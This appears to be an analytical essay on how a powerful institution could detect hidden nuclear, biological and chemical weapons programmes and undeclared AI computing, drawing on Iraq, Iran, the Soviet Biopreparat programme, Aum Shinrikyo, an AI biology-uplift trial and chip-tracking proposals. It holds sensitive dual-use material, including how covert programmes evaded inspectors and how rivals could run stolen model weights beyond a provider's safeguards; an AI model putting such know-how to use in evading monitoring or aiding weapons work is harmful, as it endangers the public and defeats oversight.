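The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify the declarations, an arrangement called safeguards.

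The agency's basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of U-235. The agency's timeliness goals are based on how long it would take to turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of the same materials in spent reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, within a year.

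These standards are easier to meet at a small store than at a large plant. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the owner could take enough for several bombs without causing a clear discrepancy. Inspectors reduce this risk by adding cameras and seals and checking the accounts more often.

Even the most careful accounts cover only the material inspectors know about. A country with a secret mine and a secret enrichment plant could leave its declared stock untouched and pass every check.

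### Iraq: a missed programme and a false alarm

Iran made the first attack on Iraq's nuclear programme in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, when its aircraft bombed the site of Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981 because Israel feared it would produce plutonium. Iraq then turned to uranium enrichment and hid the work. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Israeli raid turned an uncertain interest in weapons into a determined secret programme. It is hard to establish whether the raid delayed or hastened Iraq's progress towards a bomb, because it closed Iraq's nearest route to plutonium and Iraq might have chosen a secret programme anyway.

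Over the next decade IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year and found all of Iraq's declared material in place. But Iraq was doing some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, the site they were visiting, in buildings they did not enter. One of its enrichment methods used huge electromagnets called calutrons. Western analysts were not looking for calutrons because the United States had used them during the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them as inefficient. A covert programme can therefore escape notice by using a method that others consider obsolete.

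After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make one bomb from its declared highly enriched fuel, planning to finish between inspections. In November 1990 inspectors again found all the fuel present, because Iraq had not yet begun to process it. Inspections every six months could not give timely warning if Iraq might turn the fuel into a weapon within a few months.

The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 had overwhelming military superiority, and its ground campaign lasted about 100 hours. But when the air war began, planners had only two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later identified more than 20. The coalition could have destroyed almost any building in Iraq, but it had not identified most of the nuclear sites.

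The ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and to destroy what they found. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September another team found documents describing the bomb design. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days before letting it leave with the papers. Over the next few years the IAEA supervised the destruction of the main weapons plants and shipped the highly enriched fuel out of the country.

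The effort in Iraq was the most successful of the three, but inspectors seldom work under such favourable conditions. Iraq had lost a war and was under severe economic sanctions, and the United States was willing to bomb it again. Even so, inspectors learned of Iraq's crash programme to build a bomb only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. In 1997 the IAEA reported that it had a coherent picture of the nuclear programme and saw no sign that Iraq could still make bomb material.

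Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before an American and British bombing campaign, and did not return for four years. Without them, American analysts relied more on old assumptions and weak evidence. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies' joint assessment, concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. Part of the evidence was a shipment of aluminium tubes that most agencies thought were for enrichment centrifuges. The Department of Energy's experts disagreed, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion that Iraq had restarted the programme.

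IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 they had made 218 visits to 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which had more than a thousand staff and unrestricted access to the occupied country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

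The earlier failure helped cause the later one, because analysts who had missed so much before 1991 were reluctant to be reassured when inspectors found nothing. They had some reason to be cautious. If someone is 80% sure that a hidden programme exists, and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it, an unsuccessful search should reduce that confidence only to 74%. If inspectors have a 95% chance, it should fall to 17%. How much the findings of early 2003 should have changed people's minds therefore depended on how good the searches were, and people who believed that Iraq could hide anything could dismiss almost any result.

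An institution that always assumed the worst would make the same mistake. A chapter in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes how analysts of the Soviet military similarly leaned towards the most plausible worst case. They thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would lead only to unnecessary precautions. In Iraq, however, the overestimate helped to cause a war.

### Iran: exposed sites and missing uranium

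Iran built its first large enrichment site, at Natanz, without telling the IAEA. An exile group exposed it in August 2002, before it had begun to operate. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second site, also unfinished, inside a mountain at Fordow. Their intelligence services had been watching it for some time. Outsiders found both plants early enough to act, but they could not agree on whether Iran was building a bomb. The American agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons design work in 2003.

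In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Verification was fairly cheap, with monitoring of the deal and related inspections costing €10.4 million a year (IAEA, 2025). The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying with it. In February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They could still count the machines at declared plants, but not any that Iran might have been storing elsewhere. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) found in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that by late 2024 Iran's larger stocks and more advanced centrifuges allowed it to produce more weapon-grade uranium than it could three months earlier.

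On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attack on 22 June and struck three nuclear sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

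The attack also caused the IAEA to lose track of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is already done by the time it reaches 60%. Starting from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and ignoring losses, reaching 60% means removing about 988 atoms that are not U-235, and going from 60% to 90% means removing only about four more. The last stage therefore needs a much smaller plant than the earlier ones, which would be easier to hide. Any rival that kept some enriched uranium from before an institution took control would have the same advantage.

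The material is also easy to move. Iran keeps most of it as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Ynet cites estimates by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, that 265 to 287 kg may lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest probably at Natanz. These estimates are inferences made from outside the sites. In early 2026 the IAEA saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but it could not tell what they were doing.

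The United States and Israel launched a second, much longer campaign on 28 February 2026. The IAEA found damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. Even with control of the air, the attackers could not say how much of Iran's wider arsenal they had destroyed. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reports pre-war estimates of 2,500 to 6,000 Iranian ballistic missiles. A month into the war, American sources thought the attacks had destroyed a third of Iran's missiles and drones and had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third.

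Diplomacy has not settled the matter either. The interim deal of June 2026 was supposed to bring inspectors back to the enrichment sites, according to ABC News's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). By July, American strikes had resumed, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) described the two countries as stuck between peace and war. In November, talks were deadlocked, and inspectors had visited only one nuclear site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

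The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, as Reuters noted in *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). By late November 2026, inspectors had therefore missed about 17 checks in a row. Without these checks, the agency could not detect a diversion in time if one happened, though the gap does not mean that Iran has moved the uranium or made a bomb.

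Iran argues that the attacks made inspection impossible, because its enemies could use what inspectors learned to choose new targets. This is a convenient excuse for a government with something to hide, but the concern is reasonable. A country that expects to be attacked whatever it does has little reason to reveal its remaining material. In Iraq, the threat of force had made inspection possible, because Iraq could hope to end the sanctions and avoid further bombing by cooperating.

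Bombing also encourages states to build deeper underground. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon hurried to test weapons that might penetrate further than the bombs it had dropped on Iran's main enrichment plants. The strikes have so far slowed Iran's programme considerably, and Iran has not tested a bomb. But they replaced a large, visible programme under partial inspection with a smaller one that outsiders understand much less well.

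### How accurate were the forecasts?

The conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006) reviews past American estimates of nuclear programmes and finds that the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. The table compares some of the best-known judgments with what happened.

| Country | American judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1953 most probable for a first bomb | Tested in August 1949 |
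| China | In August 1964, a test unlikely before the end of the year | Tested in October 1964 |
| India | No warning of an imminent test | Tested in May 1974 |
| Iraq, before 1991 | Knew of only a few nuclear sites | More than 20 sites |
| Iraq, 2002 | Had restarted its programme | No active programme |

The errors had different causes. Analysts had seen China's test site in satellite photographs and knew it was nearly ready, but they thought China lacked enough plutonium for a bomb. China used uranium instead. *Intelligence Study on Failed Prediction of Nuclear Programs*, a thesis on the first Soviet, Chinese and North Korean tests, also finds different failures in each case, so no single reform would have prevented them all.

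The online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation* collects, country by country, every American assessment that events could prove right or wrong. It counts the results and tests several explanations for why the assessments improved over time. This measures overall accuracy better than a few famous mistakes do, since correct forecasts are easily forgotten. The improvement suggests that agencies can learn from their mistakes, which is encouraging for an institution meant to last for centuries.

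Other countries' agencies had similar trouble. In an article for Good Authority, a researcher who compared American, British, and East and West German intelligence on nuclear programmes describes both exaggerated panics and surprise discoveries since the Second World War. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

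A dominant institution could do without exact dates if it reliably learned that a programme existed while there was still time to act. Being wrong by a few months about China's test made little difference to anyone's options, because China was already close to testing. Missing most of Iraq's programme, however, could have deprived the coalition of its chance to stop it.

### Programmes missing from the record

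All these studies share a selection problem, because researchers can count only the programmes they know about. They learn of a programme when someone detects it, when it leads to a test, or when the country running it reveals it. They would probably miss a country that worked on a bomb for three years, gave up and destroyed its papers.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Outsiders had long suspected a weapons programme but learned its full extent only when President F. W. de Klerk disclosed it in 1993. If he had not, historians might still be arguing about whether the bombs had existed.

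Detection looks more successful than it was because the record leaves out programmes that nobody discovered. For example, if researchers know of 20 programmes and outsiders detected 15 of them in time, the success rate appears to be 75%. If another five programmes were never discovered, the true rate is 60%.

A method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake might also help estimate how many programmes remain hidden. Suppose satellites detect 12 programmes and informants detect 10, with eight on both lists. Satellites have then detected 80% of the programmes informants know about. If the two methods are independent, satellites should detect about 80% of all programmes, so the true total should be about 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one remains hidden. But a government that is good at hiding from satellites is probably also good at catching informants, in which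 case the true total is higher.

The record also omits countries that never began a programme because they expected to be caught, so it can make prevention look less effective than it was. Nobody knows which effect is larger. It is some reassurance that no unsuspected state has ever revealed a nuclear arsenal, although a state might keep a small one hidden for a crisis.

### What a dominant institution could do differently

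Several of the obstacles in these cases would disappear if the stronger side governed the whole world. The Baruch Plan needed Soviet consent, Iraq's inspectors needed a united Security Council, and Iran can still keep inspectors out. A dominant institution could enter without permission. It could also adopt the rule that Acheson and Lilienthal wanted, by owning every uranium mine, reactor and enrichment plant and treating any other as a violation. Since it would control the ground as well as the air, it could dig out a buried stockpile instead of guessing where the cylinders were. This assumes that no rival has kept a second-strike capability.

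Iraq after 1991 is the closest parallel to a dominant institution trying to keep its rivals from arming. Inspectors there dismantled a large programme and, as the occupation later confirmed, missed no continuing effort to build a bomb. But it took them about six years to be fairly confident, and Iraq was one medium-sized country whose programme they already knew about. Loyal AI might shorten those years to months, because it could read captured documents and compare purchasing records far faster than a few dozen inspectors, though it would help less with anything nobody had written down.

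More power would not by itself prevent another false alarm like the one over Iraq in 2003. An institution able to search every building could check a suspicion before using force, so it would have less excuse for relying on guesses about aluminium tubes. But it would also face less outside restraint. The French and German governments opposed the invasion of Iraq and could not stop it. No ally could refuse to join a dominant institution and no rival could punish it for a mistake, so the only restraint on it would be whatever its makers had built into it.

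Old material would be a more lasting problem. The world has more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, most of it from weapons programmes. If the institution's opening inventory missed one part in 10,000, about 120 kg would be unaccounted for, which at weapon grade is more than four significant quantities. A group with that much material would need only a workshop and some skilled people, not a mine, a reactor or an enrichment plant, so most of the signatures that exposed Iraq and Iran would be absent. The institution would therefore be much better at stopping new programmes than at finding the remains of old ones. It would have the best chance of a complete inventory if governments willingly handed over their records before it took control.

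Human sources were also important in these cases. A defector exposed the calutrons, Hussein Kamel's flight led to the discovery of the crash effort, and exiles announced the existence of Natanz. Programmes on this scale employed thousands of scientists, engineers and guards, any of whom might talk. A rival with its own loyal AI could do much of the same work with a handful of people and, like the institution in *AGI and Lock-in*, would have a staff that never defects. The institution's inspectors would then have to rely on physical traces and records, which on their own failed to reveal most of Iraq's programme before 1991.

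## Hidden biological and chemical weapons programmes

Biological weapons programmes are harder to detect than nuclear ones. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive and hard to obtain, and the IAEA has defined how many kilograms of each are significant. No such figure exists for biological weapons. Dangerous microbes occur in nature, and hospitals and research institutes keep samples of many of them. Because microbes reproduce, inspectors can learn little from the size of a stock today about how much a laboratory could have next month. The equipment is similar to what vaccine makers use and can fit in an ordinary building, with no reactor heat or centrifuge hall to detect.

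Chemical weapons are somewhat easier to trace, because anyone making them in quantity has to obtain particular ingredients. But many of those ingredients also go into pesticides, plastics and medicines, so a purchase proves little unless investigators know about the buyer.

The law does not help inspectors much either. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop or produce such weapons, but it has no inspectorate, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001. It also allows defensive research, so a laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine may be legal. With nuclear weapons, a dominant institution could avoid having to judge motives by owning every uranium mine and reactor, but taking over every hospital laboratory and drug factory would be much harder.

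### A weapons programme with a civilian front

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. A year later it founded Biopreparat, a state biotechnology organisation that made vaccines and also served as cover for weapons work. Grey Dynamics' *Sons of Biopreparat* puts its staff at 30,000. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. A visitor could therefore have met many employees doing ordinary medical work. Raymond Zilinskas of the Monterey Institute calls the Soviet effort the largest and most sophisticated offensive biological programme in the world.

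Outsiders got their best early clue from an accident in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where an anthrax epidemic killed at least 68 people in April and May 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to trace what American agencies knew. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés published the first public report in October 1979. The CIA heard similar rumours from an émigré but considered the evidence too weak to blame a weapons facility.

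As more detailed reports of the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk appeared in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. American sensors had recorded the aftermath, but nobody had recognised it for months. Loyal AI could probably have recognised it sooner by examining every image as it arrived and comparing it with hospital records and troop movements. However, the images showed only that something had gone wrong at a military site, not what the site was making.

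The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. This cover story was plausible because anthrax did occur naturally in the area and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported human deaths. American intelligence rejected the story, but some independent scientists took it seriously. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine its evidence, and he was sceptical of the agency's sources, most of whom passed on second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

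His caution was reasonable given the agencies' record. In the same years the American government accused Soviet allies of using a poison known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators eventually found that accusation unsubstantiated. Outsiders had little way of knowing that the government was right about one alleged violation and apparently wrong about the other.

The cover story lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told President George Bush that a military accident had caused the outbreak, and Meselson was able to take a team to the city that June. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility to the edge of the city, and livestock had died further along the same line. The zone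 matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

The map showed where the anthrax came from, but not what it was for. Meselson estimated that the facility had released between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought it must have released pounds. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, agreed with them and said Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

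### What the defectors revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek defected in 1992. According to FAS, Pasechnik revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. For much of the 1980s, the Reagan administration had publicly accused the Soviet Union of running a large weapons programme, and Wampler and Blanton conclude that even those accusations understated it.

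The Soviet Union responded to the accident in Sverdlovsk by establishing another plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. It could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The United States learned the full extent of the operation only after Kazakhstan became independent and let an American team visit in 1995. A plant of that size is about as conspicuous as biological weapons work gets, yet it went without a proper assessment for more than a decade.

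Yeltsin's experience suggests that a government that controls the territory does not do much better than foreign spies at finding a hidden weapons programme. He had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. He later said that the head of the KGB had ordered the production facilities scrapped, and that he had believed this was done, when in fact the laboratories had moved to another region and carried on. As president he complained that some of his own experts "did everything possible to prevent me from learning the truth".

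Yeltsin had disloyal officials, a problem that stably aligned AI is supposed to remove. An institution whose inspectors and laboratory managers were all loyal AIs could expect honest answers about its own facilities, but it would still need some way to learn about others' laboratories.

### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult with thousands of followers, substantial funds and its own scientists. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological programme as the most extensive discovered so far in any non-state group, though the comparison can't include programmes that stayed hidden.

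Aum Shinrikyo set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. As The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* recounts, members produced botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the cult released anthrax spores over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, and residents complained of a smell and a strange residue, but no people were hurt. Local officials collected a sample of fluid from the cult's building, but scientists did not identify anthrax in it until several years later.

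Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes these failures, despite the cult's resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, as evidence that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people claim. The inference is fair, but it rests on one group, and Bleek points out that repeated failure did not make the cult give up. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the detailed study of the programme by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view that the cult did better with chemicals because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes practical skill learned in a laboratory.

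On 27 June 1994 members of the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a lawsuit against it. The attack killed eight people, one of them years later, and injured hundreds. Police initially suspected a local man who had called for help and whose wife was among the worst injured.

More warnings followed in July, when people living near the cult's compound below Mount Fuji complained of foul fumes. By November police scientists had found a chemical trace of sarin in soil from the area. A national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995, and the cult responded by destroying much of its stock. Police planned a large raid for 22 March, but the cult's leaders found out. On 20 March members released hastily made sarin on five Tokyo underground trains. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's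 *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

The police had almost nine months between the two sarin attacks, and for the last four they had physical evidence pointing towards the cult. They were wary of moving against a legally recognised religious organisation, and Japan had no law against making sarin until after the Tokyo attack. A dominant institution would have fewer legal scruples, and AI investigators might have connected Matsumoto, the fumes and the cult's chemical purchases within days. The leak about the raid is a more troubling precedent, since the cult attacked partly because it knew the investigation was close to success. An institution that finds a hidden weapon therefore has to reach it before the owners realise they have been found.

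### Warnings from accidents and failures

Remote sensors played a small part in both cases. Émigrés pointed analysts towards the Sverdlovsk accident, which satellites then helped to confirm. The accident raised suspicion of the Soviet programme, and human sources later exposed it. Aum drew attention to itself through leaks of fumes and its first effective attack, and officers on the ground collected the soil samples that implicated it.

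A dominant institution could not safely rely on accidents and failed attacks to reveal hidden weapons programmes. Such failures are most common when a group is still learning, so the least competent groups give the most warning. Aum's botched releases in 1990 and 1993 gave the authorities two chances to discover its programme before it had killed anyone with a chemical or biological weapon, but they missed both. A more skilled group might make no such mistakes, and its first attack could succeed.

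This applies much more to biological than to chemical weapons. Sarin released on five crowded trains killed 13 people. To threaten a world government with chemical weapons, a rival would need quantities large enough for inspectors to trace. An infectious disease can spread far beyond its release site, so the size of a laboratory is a poor guide to how much it could harm people.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

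If Aum failed with biology because its members lacked practical skill, AI might help a similar group by teaching it that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

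The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual filters for dangerous requests switched off.

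The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

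So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. But far fewer AI users finished than the 27% forecasters had expected. Novices struggled to recognise wrong answers, and the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Danzig's point about hands-on skill.

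The trial was also easier than a real programme because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a determined group would have more than eight weeks and could recruit people with some training.

### Newer models and trained users

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new types of weapon.

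Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It applies CB-1 as a precaution because, according to the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. Anthropic called its CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same verdict on both thresholds and finds that the model shares several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

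The evidence comes mainly from expert ratings, planning exercises and automated tests, which don't measure laboratory work directly. In one exercise, five teams planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist who had a doctorate with a specialist in using AI, and two of the teams included experts on plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the expert teams, and the best non-expert plan scored higher than one of the expert plans on every measure. But the experts noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

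Experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 also found serious errors, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model usually caught these mistakes, while others left them in their plans. The novices in the laboratory trial had similar difficulty. On this evidence, AI currently helps a small team of trained biologists more than it helps amateurs, because it lets the team cover specialities it lacks. A programme that once had to recruit a dozen specialists might manage with three or four people, which would make it harder to find.

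AI models are giving more help with this kind of planning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November results from another planning exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but doubts that this method of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that such judgements depend heavily on exercises with human participants, which are slow to run. These tests don't show how the novices of 2025 would have done with the models of late 2026.

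### The AI provider as a witness

People who ask an AI for help reveal something about their plans to the company that runs it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had broken up attempts to use Claude to develop biological weapons (Vicens and Baptista, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*). *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one case involved a foreign military laboratory working on a mosquito-borne virus.

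This is a new kind of detection, because an AI company can see the questions a laboratory's scientists ask, sometimes before they have grown anything, while a satellite can photograph only the building's exterior. But it does not remove the uncertainty about motives. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company's more careful wording, that the scientists had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A military laboratory that studies a virus may be preparing a weapon, a vaccine or both, as the dispute over Sverdlovsk showed.

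A dominant institution that ran every AI service could watch for requests for help making biological or chemical weapons. A rival could avoid this by running a model on its own computers, where no provider would see or block its requests. Anthropic's safeguards include filters, restricted access and protection against theft of the model's weights, but only the last would help prevent a rival from running its own copy. Whether the institution can find a small biological programme may therefore depend partly on whether it can find the programme's computers.

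### How many people have to keep the secret

Biopreparat offers a very rough way to estimate how likely insiders are to expose a programme. If about 1,500 people knew about the weapons work throughout the 16 years between its founding in 1973 and Pasechnik's defection in 1989, there was one major defector per 24,000 person-years. At that rate, a group of five people working for three years would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of producing a defector.

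This estimate rests on a single defection, so it could be badly wrong. It may be too low, because Soviet citizens had unusual difficulty leaving their country and a dominant institution could offer informants rewards and protection. But even if members of the small group were 100 times as likely to talk as the estimate implies, there would be only about a 6% chance that any of them did. Informants are therefore a poor defence against programmes that need only five people, although they work well against programmes that need thousands.

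Until now, groups small enough to keep a secret have generally lacked the skill to build a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a much larger group, failed to build one. If AI and automated laboratories give small groups that ability, the institution will lose most of its potential witnesses. It will then have to control access to the necessary tools and materials, or watch individuals closely enough to notice how they use them.

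## Finding hidden AI computing facilities

A small group could use AI to do work that once needed a large staff, so a dominant institution would want to know where the world's AI computers were. Researchers usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 AI chips that would provide the same capacity. If one H100 could run one AI as able as a human specialist, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would have about as many AI specialists as Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, had experts on deadly pathogens. The AIs could design weapons, plan an attack or look for weaknesses in the institution's software, and none of them would defect. The real number of AI workers per chip might be much higher or lower, but every AI workforce needs computers, which take up space, use electricity and give off heat.

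Researchers have studied how to find hidden AI computers mainly for treaties in which states would agree to limit AI development. Treaty inspectors need permission to enter a country, and they have to check its computers without learning its secrets. A dominant institution could open any building and read any record. But its task would be harder in one respect, because the proposed treaties mostly aim to stop states from training powerful new models, which takes a great deal of computing. A rival that had stolen the weights of an existing model would only have to run it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that control becomes much more difficult once existing models are dangerous, because people can already run small models on a laptop.

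Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give inspectors three tasks: stopping the misuse of computers they already monitor, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored owners, and finding undeclared computers. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, which a dominant institution could do without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared computers to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They consider only specialised AI chips, but a rival might also use gaming cards and ordinary processors.

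### Following chips from the factory

Tracking AI chips from the factory is easier than finding them later, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that matter for AI chips. Inspectors at those plants could record every chip and follow it to a monitored data centre.

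This is very different from searching for data centres, which are numerous and mostly irrelevant. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity that data centres used, so inspectors visiting them all would have spent most of their time on non-AI computers.

A dominant institution could go further and own every chip plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret plant for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A secret plant would be more practical for a rival that needed fewer or simpler chips, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the computers it supplied. A ruler planning centuries ahead might worry more that very advanced AI could discover a new way to make chips, which Scher and Thiergart say could bypass the monitored plants.

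Chips could also go missing after they left the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate how well random checks would catch a batch of chips that someone had tampered with. If inspectors test a fraction *p* of all chips and *n* of the chips are bad, the chance of testing at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testing one chip in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000. The institution could check for stolen chips in the same way if it kept a register and asked owners to produce chips chosen at random. At the same sampling rate, one round would almost certainly reveal the loss of 10,000 chips but would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the loss of 100. A treaty body might have to accept missing small thefts to save money, but an institution with as many loyal inspectors as it wanted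 could check every chip.

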